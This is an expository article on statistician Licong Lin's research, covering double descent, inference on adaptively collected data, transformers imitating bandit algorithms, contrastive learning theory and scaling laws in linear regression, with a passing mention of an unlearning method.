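# Licong Lin: career and research in learning theory and language model unlearning

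## Education, advisers and early statistical work

Licong Lin is a statistician who works on the theory of machine learning and began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley in 2021. AI safety researchers know Lin mainly for Negative Preference Optimization, a 2024 method from a paper on which Lin and Ruiqi Zhang were joint first authors. It is a method for unlearning, which means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. Safety is a small part of Lin's work, however, and the selected papers on Lin's homepage include two under "AI safety alignment" and twelve under headings such as deep learning and statistical inference. In January 2026 the homepage still described Lin as a fifth-year PhD student, and no dissertation or later post had turned up by December.

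### What learning theory studies

Statistical learning theory studies when a model fitted to a limited sample will also predict well on new data. Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this using one example, or a few, at each step. The ultimate goal is a low test error, which is the average error on data outside the training set.

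A low loss on training data doesn't guarantee that a model will predict well on new data. A model with enough parameters can fit the noise in its sample as well as the pattern, so the older advice was to keep models small or penalize complicated ones. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can have billions of parameters and still predict well. Peter Bartlett, one of Lin's two advisers, gave a talk on this puzzle in November 2024. According to the notice at Bay Area Science, simple gradient methods find excellent solutions to optimization problems that look hard in theory, and the resulting models predict well even without an explicit effort to limit their complexity. Much of Lin's research analyzes models simple enough to solve exactly and identifies the sources of their error.

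### From Peking University to Berkeley

Lin studied statistics at Peking University from September 2017 to July 2021. Lin's March 2024 résumé lists first place nationally in probability and statistics in the 2020 S.-T. Yau College Student Mathematics Contest. The earliest research project in the résumé dates from December 2019. Lin worked with Cheng Zhang of Peking University on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. The algorithm treats the current sample as a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the likely values, and the user must choose a formula for the particle's kinetic energy. The project used a neural network for this formula, which Lin says improved the sampling significantly.

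In May 2020, Lin began a second project with Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. It became Lin's first listed paper. Lin started a PhD at Berkeley in August 2021, advised by Song Mei and Bartlett.

Mei belongs to Berkeley's statistics department and to its department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. The Sloan Foundation's *2025 Fellows* list includes Mei among the mathematicians, and Amazon Science's *Song Mei* page records a 2023 research award for work on the mathematical foundations of generative AI. Lin's papers on transformers, including *Transformers as Decision Makers*, are collaborations with Mei. Bartlett is a professor of computer science and statistics at Berkeley, according to CITRIS's undated biography, *Professor Peter Bartlett*. The 2024 talk notice also lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind. Lin and Bartlett have worked together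 on scaling laws, which are formulas for how test error falls as models and datasets grow.

Lin also worked on unlearning with Ruiqi Zhang and Yu Bai. Like Lin, Zhang came to Berkeley from Peking University and had the same two advisers. Zhang has since graduated and announced a move to the trading firm Citadel Securities as a quantitative researcher, starting in April 2026. Bai completed a PhD at Stanford in 2019. The csauthors.net page *Yu Bai* lists Salesforce Research as Bai's other affiliation, without dates.

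### Splitting up the test error

In *What Causes the Test Error?*, Lin and Dobriban (2020) studied double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Lin and Dobriban set out to find which source of randomness causes the peak.

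Their main model is a two-layer network with no nonlinearity. Each input $x$ has $d$ features, and the true label is a linear function of them plus noise. The first layer is a random matrix $W$ that compresses the $d$ features into $p$ new ones, with $p$ no larger than $d$, and it stays fixed after the initial draw. Training touches only the second layer, a list of $p$ weights $\beta$, so the prediction is

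$$\hat f(x) = (Wx)^\top \beta .$$

Ridge regression chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimize the squared error on the $n$ training examples plus a penalty proportional to $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$. The penalty discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

A trained network depends on three random draws: the training inputs ($s$, for samples), the noise in their labels ($l$) and the initial matrix $W$ ($i$). Retraining with fresh draws changes the prediction at a given point, and the variance is the average squared deviation of that prediction from its mean. The test error is the sum of the variance, the squared bias (the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all the draws) and the noise in the test labels, which no model can remove.

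Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, is a classical way of dividing such a variance among its causes. To get the part due to the samples alone, hold the samples fixed, average the prediction over everything else, and see how much that average still moves when the samples change:

$$V_s = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f \mid s]\big), \qquad V_{si} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f \mid s,i]\big) - V_s - V_i .$$

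The second quantity is an interaction, which measures the variance that samples and initialization cause together beyond what each causes alone. With three sources, the total variance is the sum of seven parts.

Lin and Dobriban derived exact formulas for all seven in the limit where $p$, $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion. Their main illustration has signal strength 1, label noise of standard deviation 0.3, a weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, and $p/d = 0.8$. Evaluating the formulas for that case at the interpolation threshold, $p = n$, gives these values:

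| Part of the variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Samples with initialization | 0.79 |
| Samples, label noise and initialization together | 0.24 |
| Samples with label noise | 0.17 |
| Samples alone | 0.14 |
| Initialization alone | 0.13 |
| Label noise alone, or with initialization | 0 |

So more than half of the variance cannot be attributed to the data or the initialization alone. In 2020 Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues had split the variance of a related model by removing labels, initialization and samples in that order, and had concluded that label noise and initialization dominate. But a sequential split assigns each interaction to whichever source comes first. In the example above, taking initialization before samples attributes about 0.9 to initialization and 0.14 to samples. Reversing the order attributes about 0.9 to samples and 0.13 to initialization. The network is the same in both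 cases, so a statement like "initialization causes most of the error" has no definite meaning unless it specifies how the interaction is assigned.

The same split locates the double descent peak. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero at the threshold, exactly two parts grow without limit, the interaction of samples with initialization and the three-way interaction, while the others settle at finite values. A better penalty removes the peak altogether. The best choice in this model is

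$$\lambda^* = \frac{d}{n}\left(1 - \frac{p}{d} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\alpha$ the signal strength, and with it the test error never rises as $p/d$ grows. The difference is large. In the example, $\lambda = 0.01$ gives a test error of about 1.64, which is worse than the 1.09 one would get by predicting zero every time. The formula recommends $\lambda^* \approx 0.36$, and the error drops to about 0.65. At least here, then, double descent is mostly a symptom of too little regularization. With a small fixed penalty even extra data can do harm, if it moves the model toward the threshold.

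The decomposition also gives one reason ensembles work. Averaging the predictions of many networks that share a training set but start from different matrices $W$ removes every part of the variance that involves initialization, which is roughly four fifths of the variance in the table.

Lin and Dobriban admit that they do not fully understand why the interactions are so large. Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington independently reached similar conclusions for a nonlinear network with a different kind of random initialization, so the finding seems less likely to be specific to one setup. Lin and Dobriban also extended their formulas for bias, variance and total error to nonlinear networks and tested their predictions on a dataset of superconductors. However, the first layer is not trained in any of these networks, while all layers of a transformer are, so the exact proportions in the table shouldn't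 be expected to carry over to transformers.

### When earlier results decide the next sample

At Berkeley, Lin's first long project turned from prediction to inference, which involves measuring the uncertainty of an estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that should capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. The standard method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the error of an average over many independent observations follows a bell curve of known width. In many modern datasets, however, the observations aren't independent. A doctor may choose a treatment based on how earlier patients did, and a website may show more visitors whichever version of a page is performing better.

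For example, suppose a drug helps half of all patients. A doctor tries it on one patient, stops if it fails, and tries it on one more if it works. Half the time the recorded success rate is 0. Otherwise it is either 1/2 or 1, so 3/4 on average. Over many such trials the recorded rate averages 3/8, although the true rate is 1/2. The average is too low because an early failure ends the sampling, so no later results can offset it, while a second result dilutes an early success. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that sample means are too low on average in this way under quite natural conditions on the collection procedure.

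Besides bias, another problem is that the number of patients who receive a drug now depends on chance, and could be 500 in one run of the experiment and perhaps 40 in another. The errors across runs then follow a mixture of bell curves of different widths, which may not itself be a bell curve.

In *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2023) simulated how an ordinary estimate can fail on such data. They gave two treatments the same true effect and added 1,000 background variables, four of which mattered. A bandit algorithm, which keeps choosing among options while it learns which works best, picked the treatments for 950 successive subjects. Over 1,000 repetitions, the standardized error of the estimate averaged −0.07 instead of zero. That shift is small, but the confidence intervals consistently contained the true value less often than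 their stated rate.

Their remedy needs one extra piece of information, the probability $p_i$ with which the algorithm would have chosen the treatment for subject $i$. Someone who ran the algorithm can usually recover this. The procedure has two stages. The first part of the data goes to estimating a function $h$ that captures the influence of the background variables $z_i$. The second part goes to solving an equation for the treatment effect $\theta$, which for a single treatment reads

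$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - p_i}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}}\,\big(y_i - x_i\theta - h(z_i)\big) = 0 ,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if subject $i$ got the treatment and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the outcome.

Subtracting $p_i$ makes each term average zero at the true effect, whatever happened before. It also ensures that small errors in $h$ have almost no effect on the estimate. The square root corrects for the adaptivity. A subject with a 50 percent chance of treatment gets a weight of 2, and a subject with a 1 percent chance gets a weight of about 10, so every term has the same amount of noise whatever treatment probability the algorithm had set. The total noise no longer differs from run to run, and a version of the central limit theorem for dependent data applies again.

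The method requires the algorithm to keep exploring. If it nearly stops offering a treatment, the weights become very large and the guarantee no longer holds. Much of the paper is about how much exploration is enough. Some older intervals don't rely on the central limit theorem and hold at any sample size, but they can be much wider. The paper appeared in *The Annals of Statistics* in 2025.

Koulik Khamaru and colleagues had already proved a discouraging result for the case where the selection probabilities are unknown. In a linear model with $d$ variables, if the collection procedure may adapt without restriction, the squared error for even a single coefficient can be larger than normal by a factor of order $d$, whatever estimator is used. In *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023), Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, including Khamaru and Cun-Hui Zhang of Rutgers University, studied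 how much the error increases under real procedures. They assumed that only $k$ of the $d$ variables depend on past results and that the rest are independent from one subject to the next. The factor then drops from $d$ to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, if a doctor has 100 facts about each patient but only four affect the choice of treatment, the typical error is about five times smaller than in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

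Ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a linear model, reaches this rate if the sample is somewhat larger than $d^2$ and the independent variables are centered when they don't average zero. It doesn't fix the confidence intervals, because the errors may still not follow a bell curve even when $k = 1$. For that case the group built a second estimator, TALE, which solves a two-stage equation similar to the one above. Its errors do follow a bell curve, but only under the further assumption that the independent variables average zero.

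### Other statistical papers

Several shorter collaborations from the same years study methods whose assumptions are partly wrong. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) considered predictions that change what they predict, as a traffic forecast changes the traffic. They proved that planning with an imperfect model of this feedback leads to a fixed error from the imperfection plus a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, far faster than the rates guaranteed for bandit methods that assume nothing about the feedback. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on this idea for settings with several competing predictors.

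In *Near-optimal multiple testing in Bayesian linear models with finite-sample FDR control*, Ahn, Lin and Mei (2022) designed a procedure for multiple testing, the task of picking out the few variables that matter among very many. The procedure limits the expected share of false picks even if its model of the outcome is wrong. They conjecture, based on simulations and physics-style calculations, that it also finds nearly as many true variables as possible when the model is right. They advise against using it directly on real data.

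In a 2023 preprint, Lin, Michael Celentano, Zhou Fan and Mei worked on variational inference, which replaces an intractable probability distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. The usual family treats all unknowns as independent, and *Proof of The TAP Free Energy for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) explains that this can fail when there are very many of them. The preprint studies a correction from the physics of disordered magnets called the TAP free energy. *TAP Accuracy Below the Fluctuation Scale and Universal Posterior Geometry* (2026) cites the preprint among the rigorous results on that correction.

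In 2025, Lin returned to estimating treatment effects in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, written with Xuelin Yang, Susan Athey, Michael Jordan and Guido Imbens. Their method combines a small randomized experiment with a larger observational dataset, and chooses the weight on the observational data by checking how well the combined estimate predicts held-out parts of the experiment. In their main example, the estimated effect of a program is about +\$1,800 from the experiment alone, but −\$15,200 from an unadjusted comparison with 2,490 people outside the experiment. The method gives that comparison almost no weight. When the observational estimate is adjusted for differences between the groups, its average weight rises to 0.77. The American Statistical Association's program page for Lin lists him as a co-author of a talk on this work scheduled for August 4, 2026.

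## Theory papers with Song Mei on transformers and contrastive learning

Starting in 2023, Lin and Mei applied the same statistical approach to transformers and to models that link images with text. Their main theorems describe what a model has learned once training brings its loss close to the minimum, and bound how much data this takes.

### Learning to choose from past results

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the model's parameters. For example, a language model might read three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth.

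In-context reinforcement learning extends this to decisions that earn rewards. In a simple bandit problem, a gambler has 200 plays on five slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Sticking to the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying all five equally often wastes plays on bad machines. The usual measure of a strategy is its regret, the reward it loses compared with always playing the best machine. In the in-context version, a transformer takes the record of past plays and payouts as input and outputs the next choice. If its choices improve as the record grows, it is in effect running a learning algorithm.

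In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) analyzed how ordinary supervised training can produce such a model. The training data records an algorithm playing all $T$ rounds on each of many different bandits. An expert, which may know more than the transformer, then labels every round with a recommended action, and the transformer is trained to predict each label from the earlier rounds alone. In algorithm distillation, a 2022 method from Michael Laskin and colleagues, the labels are the choices of the algorithm that collected the data. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead used an expert that knows the payout chances and always names the best machine.

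The transformer can't copy knowledge that its input doesn't contain. Lin, Bai and Mei proved that it learns the expert's average behavior given the visible history:

$$\pi(a \mid \text{history}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{expert's probability of choosing } a \;\big|\; \text{history}\big].$$

For example, suppose machine A is best in 70 percent of the training bandits that fit the history so far, and machine B is best in the other 30 percent. A transformer trained on best-machine labels will then choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. This is Thompson sampling, a classical bandit algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. The model therefore explores when the history leaves the best machine uncertain, even though none of its labels is an exploratory play. Lee and colleagues had already proved this link to Thompson sampling, and their trained models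 did explore.

The theorem also bounds how far the transformer's total reward can fall from that of its target $\pi$. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\, T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $c$ is a constant. The covering number $\mathcal N$ measures the model's capacity. It counts how many models one would need so that every possible setting of the parameters behaves almost like one of them. Its logarithm grows with the width of the transformer and with the square of its depth. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far even the best transformer of that size is from the target, and more data doesn't reduce it. The factor $T^2$ is there because one wrong choice changes the history on which all later choices depend.

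The factor $\mathcal R$ measures the mismatch between the target and the algorithm that collected the data. It is the average, over histories that the target would produce, of

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{target's probability of the action in round } t}{\text{collector's probability of that action}} .$$

If the collector is the target, as in algorithm distillation, then $\mathcal R = 1$. If the collector instead picks among five machines at random while the target picks one with certainty, each round multiplies $\mathcal R$ by 5, and after ten rounds it is almost 10 million. The data then contains hardly any histories like those the transformer will face when it acts for itself. Lin and colleagues recommend mixing in some records from the expert or from a similar algorithm. If a tenth of the records come from the target, $\mathcal R$ can't exceed about 10, however many rounds are played.

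### Which algorithms a transformer can represent

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, meaning that some transformer of reasonable size comes close to the target. Lin and colleagues proved that such transformers exist for three algorithms by working out suitable parameters by hand.

LinUCB is an algorithm for bandits in which a list of $d$ numbers describes each option and the average reward is a linear function of those numbers. It estimates that function by ridge regression, adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, and picks the option with the highest total, so it may choose an option because little is known about it. In the construction, successive attention layers (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input) carry out steps of accelerated gradient descent on the regression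 problem. This faster variant of gradient descent keeps the number of layers at $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

For Thompson sampling in the same kind of bandit, the transformer also has to compute the square root of a matrix, which the construction approximates in a standard way with ratios of polynomials. UCB-VI handles problems where an action also changes the next situation, as in a board game. If one game has $H$ steps, a transformer with $2H+8$ layers can exactly reproduce a slightly randomized version of UCB-VI. All three algorithms have near-optimal regret in their settings, so a transformer that imitates them closely enough does too.

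The paper proves that good parameters exist, but only partly shows that training finds them. Its error bound applies to whichever parameters make the training labels most probable. The bound assumes that the optimizer reaches those parameters, and the paper doesn't prove that gradient descent does. The guarantee also covers only problems like those in training. In early experiments, the transformers did badly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the game lasted longer. Because the method imitates a target, it can't do better than that target.

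The guarantees also require an enormous amount of data. For LinUCB with $A$ options, the paper bounds $\log\mathcal N$ by roughly $T^{3.5}d^2A^3$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $n$ must then reach about $T^{6.5}A^3$ to guarantee that the error from training is as small as LinUCB's regret. For 200 rounds and 10 options, that is around $10^{18}$ records.

The experiments needed far fewer. Lin and colleagues trained a small, eight-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one test, they used 100,000 records of LinUCB playing bandits with 10 options for 200 rounds. The model did about as well as LinUCB and better than Thompson sampling. In another test, with five slot machines, half the records came from random play and half from Thompson sampling, and each label was the best machine. The model matched Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts, but both did worse than UCB,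 the simple version of LinUCB for slot machines.

They then varied the share of Thompson sampling records from 0% to 100%. Regret rose as the share fell, in line with the role of $\mathcal R$. Yet even a model trained only on random play imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, by which point the worst-case $\mathcal R$ is enormous. The theorem correctly identifies the algorithm the model learns to imitate and the risk from a large $\mathcal R$, but it greatly overstates how much data these small problems need.

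### Contrastive learning and sufficient statistics

Lin's other line of work with Mei concerns contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. The best-known example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model. It has two encoders, networks that turn an image or a caption into a list of numbers, and a score $S(x,y)$ for how well image $x$ fits caption $y$. Training takes a batch of $K$ images with their captions and asks the model to find the right caption for each image. The loss for the first image is

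$$-\log\frac{e^{S(x_1,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{S(x_1,y_j)}} ,$$

and a matching term asks for the right image for each caption. The encoders turn out to be useful for many tasks that play no part in this training, and the theory tries to explain why.

The explanation builds on the classical idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to some unknown quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, with both cases equally likely, and someone tosses it twice to find out which. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic. If exactly one toss lands heads, it is equally likely to be the first or the second under either bias, so knowing the order doesn't help identify the bias.

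Most summaries lose some information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here, the two tosses carry 0.33 bits of information about the bias. The number of heads carries the same amount, but the first toss alone carries only 0.19 bits. One could call the first toss an approximately sufficient statistic, with a loss of 0.14 bits.

In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced approximate sufficiency as a way to judge encoders. The data is now an image $X$, the unknown quantity is its caption $Y$, and the summary is the encoder's output $f(X)$. The information lost is

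$$\mathrm{Suff}(f) = I(X;Y) - I(f(X);Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. Smaller values are better, and zero means that the encoder has kept everything in the image that bears on the caption.

Their central result connects this quantity to the training loss. The best possible score is

$$S_\star(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)} ,$$

which compares how often an image and a caption occur together with how often they would under random pairing. A model with this score knows the exact probability of every caption for a given image. For a model with some other score, the extra loss in very large batches measures how far its implied caption probabilities are from the true ones. The model computes those probabilities from the encoder's output, so if they are nearly right, the output must have kept nearly all the relevant information. In symbols,

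$$\mathrm{Suff}(f)\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{C}{K}\Big)\times\big(\text{loss of } f-\text{lowest possible loss}\big).$$

The constant $C$ depends on an assumption that no image and caption occur together far more or less often than they would under random pairing. This is a strong assumption for real data, since a detailed caption may fit one image and almost no others.

Oko and colleagues then studied particular uses, such as classifying images without labeled examples and generating images from text. They assumed that images and text follow a specific hierarchical probability model. Under that assumption, transformers can efficiently approximate the necessary functions by belief propagation, a method that passes probabilities between connected variables. Like the LinUCB result, this one is about what transformers can represent.

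### Training on altered copies

In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, Lin and Mei (2025) extended the idea to training without captions. Their main example is SimCLR, a 2020 method that makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, recoloring or blurring, then trains a model to match copies of the same original. Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two copies, and $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$ is the information about one copy that the encoder loses when it encodes the other.

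For an encoder trained on $n$ pairs, they bounded $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$ by the sum of an approximation error and a generalization error. The approximation error is the extra loss of the best encoder in the chosen class, and does not depend on $n$. The generalization error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the capacity of the class. It does not depend on the batch size, so the result also covers the very large batches that SimCLR and CLIP use.

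Suppose the later task is to predict some quantity $h_\star(x)$, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Lin and Mei proved that some function of the encoder's output achieves a mean squared error of at most

$$c\Big(B^2\sqrt{\mathrm{Suff}(f)}+\epsilon_{\mathcal G}\Big),\qquad \epsilon_{\mathcal G}=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_\star(g(x))-h_\star(x))^2\big],$$

where $g$ is a random alteration and $B$ limits the size of the answers. The argument has two steps. If the alterations rarely change the right answer, then the answer for the second copy is close to the answer for the original. And if the encoder has lost little information, its output for the first copy predicts the second copy almost as well as the full first copy does. So the output also predicts the answer.

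The term $\epsilon_{\mathcal G}$ is the error caused by a badly chosen alteration. Recoloring does little harm if the later task is to recognize dogs, but it would ruin the task of telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and extra training data wouldn't help. The square root also slows the improvement from adding data. Since $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ at best, its contribution to the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that contribution takes 16 times as many pairs.

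This theorem promises only that a good function of the encoder's output exists. To show that a few labeled examples are enough to find one, Lin and Mei worked through linear regression. Each input has $d$ features, the label is a linear function of them plus noise, and there are $m$ labeled examples. Fitting all $d$ features directly gives an error of order $d/m$ beyond the unavoidable noise. If a linear encoder first compresses the input to $p$ numbers, the excess error is at most of order

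$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Suff}(f)}+\epsilon_{\mathcal G}+\frac{p\log m}{m} .$$

With 1,000 features, an encoder output of 10 numbers and 2,000 labeled examples, $d/m$ is 0.5, while the last term is about 0.04. If the other two terms are also small, most of the learning has come from the unlabeled data. The result also requires that the part of the input the encoder discards average zero for any value of the part it keeps. Otherwise, a good predictor may exist but be nonlinear.

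They also gave a case in which SimCLR finds such an encoder. The alteration erases half of the features, adds random noise to all of them and rescales each half to length 1. The bound on $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$ is then roughly $\sqrt{dp/n}$, times a constant that is moderate only if the noise is fairly strong. But strong noise also changes the right answer, which raises $\epsilon_{\mathcal G}$ and limits the strength of the guarantee.

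In another example, each text consists of two words on an unknown topic, and the alteration drops one of them. The theory again guarantees a good topic classifier, this time for a variant of the contrastive loss. The required number of pairs grows like the fifth power of the vocabulary size times the eleventh power of the number of topics. Ignoring constants, even a vocabulary of 20 words with five topics would require about $10^{14}$ pairs to bring the bound on the lost information down to 1.

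Like the theorem for decision making, these theorems describe the model with the lowest training loss, not how training reaches it. Lin and Mei list this as an open question. Another open question concerns redundancy. An encoder that copies its input loses no information, so approximate sufficiency alone can't explain why learned encoders are convenient to use. In the linear example, the encoder has to compress because it is limited to $p$ numbers.

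### Later work on contrastive learning

Other groups have since developed related theory. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, which Mehta and Harchaoui presented at ICML in July 2025, gives a framework for predicting on a new task without labeled data. The framework identifies the quantities to be learned for such predictions and the conditional independence relationships involved.

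Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, proved error bounds that improve as the number of mismatched examples per input, $m$, increases. Several older bounds get worse with $m$, although in practice more mismatched examples help, and CLIP uses 32,768. The new bounds are of order $1/m+1/\sqrt n$ if every input has its own mismatched examples, and $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$ if all inputs share one set. Li and colleagues also proved that as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum, the model's ability to rank matching items above mismatched ones approaches the best possible.

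Li and colleagues extend the results of Oko, Lin, Cai and Mei. They note that the earlier paper had already reached a comparable $1/m$ rate by a different method, and they use its framework to apply their own bounds to classification without labeled examples. Their proof covers a wider range of losses.

They also trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs while varying $m$, the number of shared mismatched examples. Accuracy rose with $m$ and then leveled off. Their bound for shared examples puts that point at about $m = n$, and their bound for separate examples at $\sqrt n$. The observed point fell between the two, closer to $n$.

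## Theory papers with Peter Bartlett on scaling laws and gradient descent

Lin's papers with Bartlett analyze the training process, which the theorems on transformers and contrastive learning mostly leave out. They use much simpler models to make this analysis possible. Two study scaling laws in linear regression, and a third examines the minimum number of steps gradient descent needs to separate two classes of data.

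### Why larger models keep improving

A well-known scaling law for language models comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$\text{test error}\;\approx\; E+\frac{c_1}{M^{a_1}}+\frac{c_2}{N^{a_2}} .$$

Here $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the amount of training data, and $E$ the error that no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

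In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the Chinchilla formula conflicts with classical statistics because it has no variance term that grows with $M$. In classical theory, that term means a larger model should do worse beyond some size.

They studied the conflict in a linear model. Each input $x$ varies along infinitely many independent directions, and its variance along direction $i$ is $i^{-a}$, with $a>1$. If $a=2$, for example, the tenth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. The label is a linear function of $x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and all directions have equally large coefficients on average. The model receives only $M$ random combinations of the input's components, called a sketch, and fits one weight to each. SGD uses each of the $N$ training examples once, with a step size that starts at $\eta$ and halves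 at regular intervals.

For noise of variance 1 and a small enough $\eta$, they proved that the average test error is

$$\sigma^2+\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{M^{a-1}}\right)+\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{(N_{\text{eff}}\,\eta)^{(a-1)/a}}\right),\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\log N},$$

where $\Theta$ means that the expression is correct up to constant factors. This has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, with no term that grows with $M$.

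The variance stays small because SGD learns the directions at different speeds. Each step shrinks the remaining error along direction $i$ by a factor of about $1-\eta\, i^{-a}$. After $N$ steps, SGD has learned roughly the first $(\eta N)^{1/a}$ directions and has barely moved along the others. Each learned direction adds about $\sigma^2/N$ to the variance, so the total is $\sigma^2$ times

$$\frac{\min\{M,\,(N_{\text{eff}}\,\eta)^{1/a}\}}{N_{\text{eff}}} .$$

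For example, with $a=2$, $\eta=1$ and 10,000 examples, SGD learns about 100 directions if one ignores the logarithm. A model with 1,000 parameters then has a variance of about $0.01\sigma^2$, while fitting all 1,000 by ordinary least squares would give about ten times as much. Making the model even larger adds no variance. This effect is called implicit regularization because SGD limits the model's complexity without an explicit penalty.

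For large models, Lin and colleagues' formula makes the variance about $\eta$ times the error from directions the model has not learned, so the variance shrinks at the same rate and affects only the constant. They describe the variance as strictly smaller in order than the other errors, which is slightly stronger than the formula supports. The formula still explains why the variance isn't visible when fitting a scaling law.

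### Dividing a fixed budget

With $a=2$, and again setting constants to 1 and ignoring logarithms, the reducible error is

$$\frac1M+\frac1{\sqrt N} .$$

Quadrupling $M$ cuts the first term to a quarter, and quadrupling $N$ cuts the second in half. With $M=100$ and $N=10{,}000$, the error is 0.02. Quadrupling the parameters lowers it to 0.0125, quadrupling the data lowers it to 0.015, and doing both lowers it to 0.0075.

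Training takes roughly $M\times N$ units of compute, since each example requires an update to every parameter. For a compute budget of one million, the best choice is about 160 parameters and 6,300 examples, which gives an error of 0.019, compared with 0.033 for 1,000 of each. If the budget grows eightfold, the best model has twice as many parameters, uses four times as much data, and has half the error. In general, the best $M$ grows like $C^{1/(a+1)}$ and the best $N$ like $C^{a/(a+1)}$, where $C$ is the budget, so data should always grow faster than the model.

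The simulations agree closely with the theorem. Lin and colleagues averaged the error over 1,000 random draws of the sketch and the true coefficients, then fitted the Chinchilla formula. For $a=1.5$ the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, against predictions of 0.5 and 0.33. For $a=2$ they were 1.07 and 0.49, against 1 and 0.5. Because the simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, these results don't test whether the theory applies to language models.

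### Several passes over the same data

A scaling law that assumes fresh data is of limited use once the data runs out. In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) let SGD take $L > N$ steps on $N$ examples. They also let the importance of the directions vary, with direction $i$ now contributing $i^{-b}$ to the variance of the labels. A smaller $b$ puts more of the signal in directions that SGD learns late.

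If $a>b>1$, the reducible error is of order $M^{1-b}+L^{(1-b)/a}$ for any $L$ up to about $N^{a/b}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This formula doesn't include the number of examples, so for up to about $N^{a/b-1}$ passes, reusing examples gives the same error as using new ones, up to a constant factor.

The gain stops because repetition can't average away the noise in a fixed set of labels. More steps let SGD learn more directions, but each direction still adds about $\sigma^2/N$ to the variance. The table shows this for $a=2$, $b=1.5$ and 8,000 examples, assuming a large model and noise of variance 1. It sets all constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms and the small error from the random order of the examples.

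| Passes | Directions learned | Error from unlearned directions | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 0.106 | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 253 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.135 |

Here the two errors are equal at $N^{a/b-1} = 20$ passes. The gain is modest at this size but grows with the dataset. With 8 million examples, 200 passes would reduce their sum from 0.019 to 0.010.

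If $b$ is at least $a$, one pass with a well-chosen step size achieves the best rate in this analysis. Extra passes also don't help when the model is so small that its size limits the error. When they do help, they reduce the data needed but not the computation. With a compute budget of $10^{12}$ and the same $a$ and $b$, one pass and multiple passes reach about the same error, but multiple passes need roughly a million examples instead of 100 million.

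In simulations with these exponents and 1,000 parameters, the error fell with $N$ at close to the predicted rates, $N^{-0.25}$ for one pass and $N^{-0.33}$ for several. Reused data worked as well as fresh data until the number of passes crossed a threshold. Lin and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

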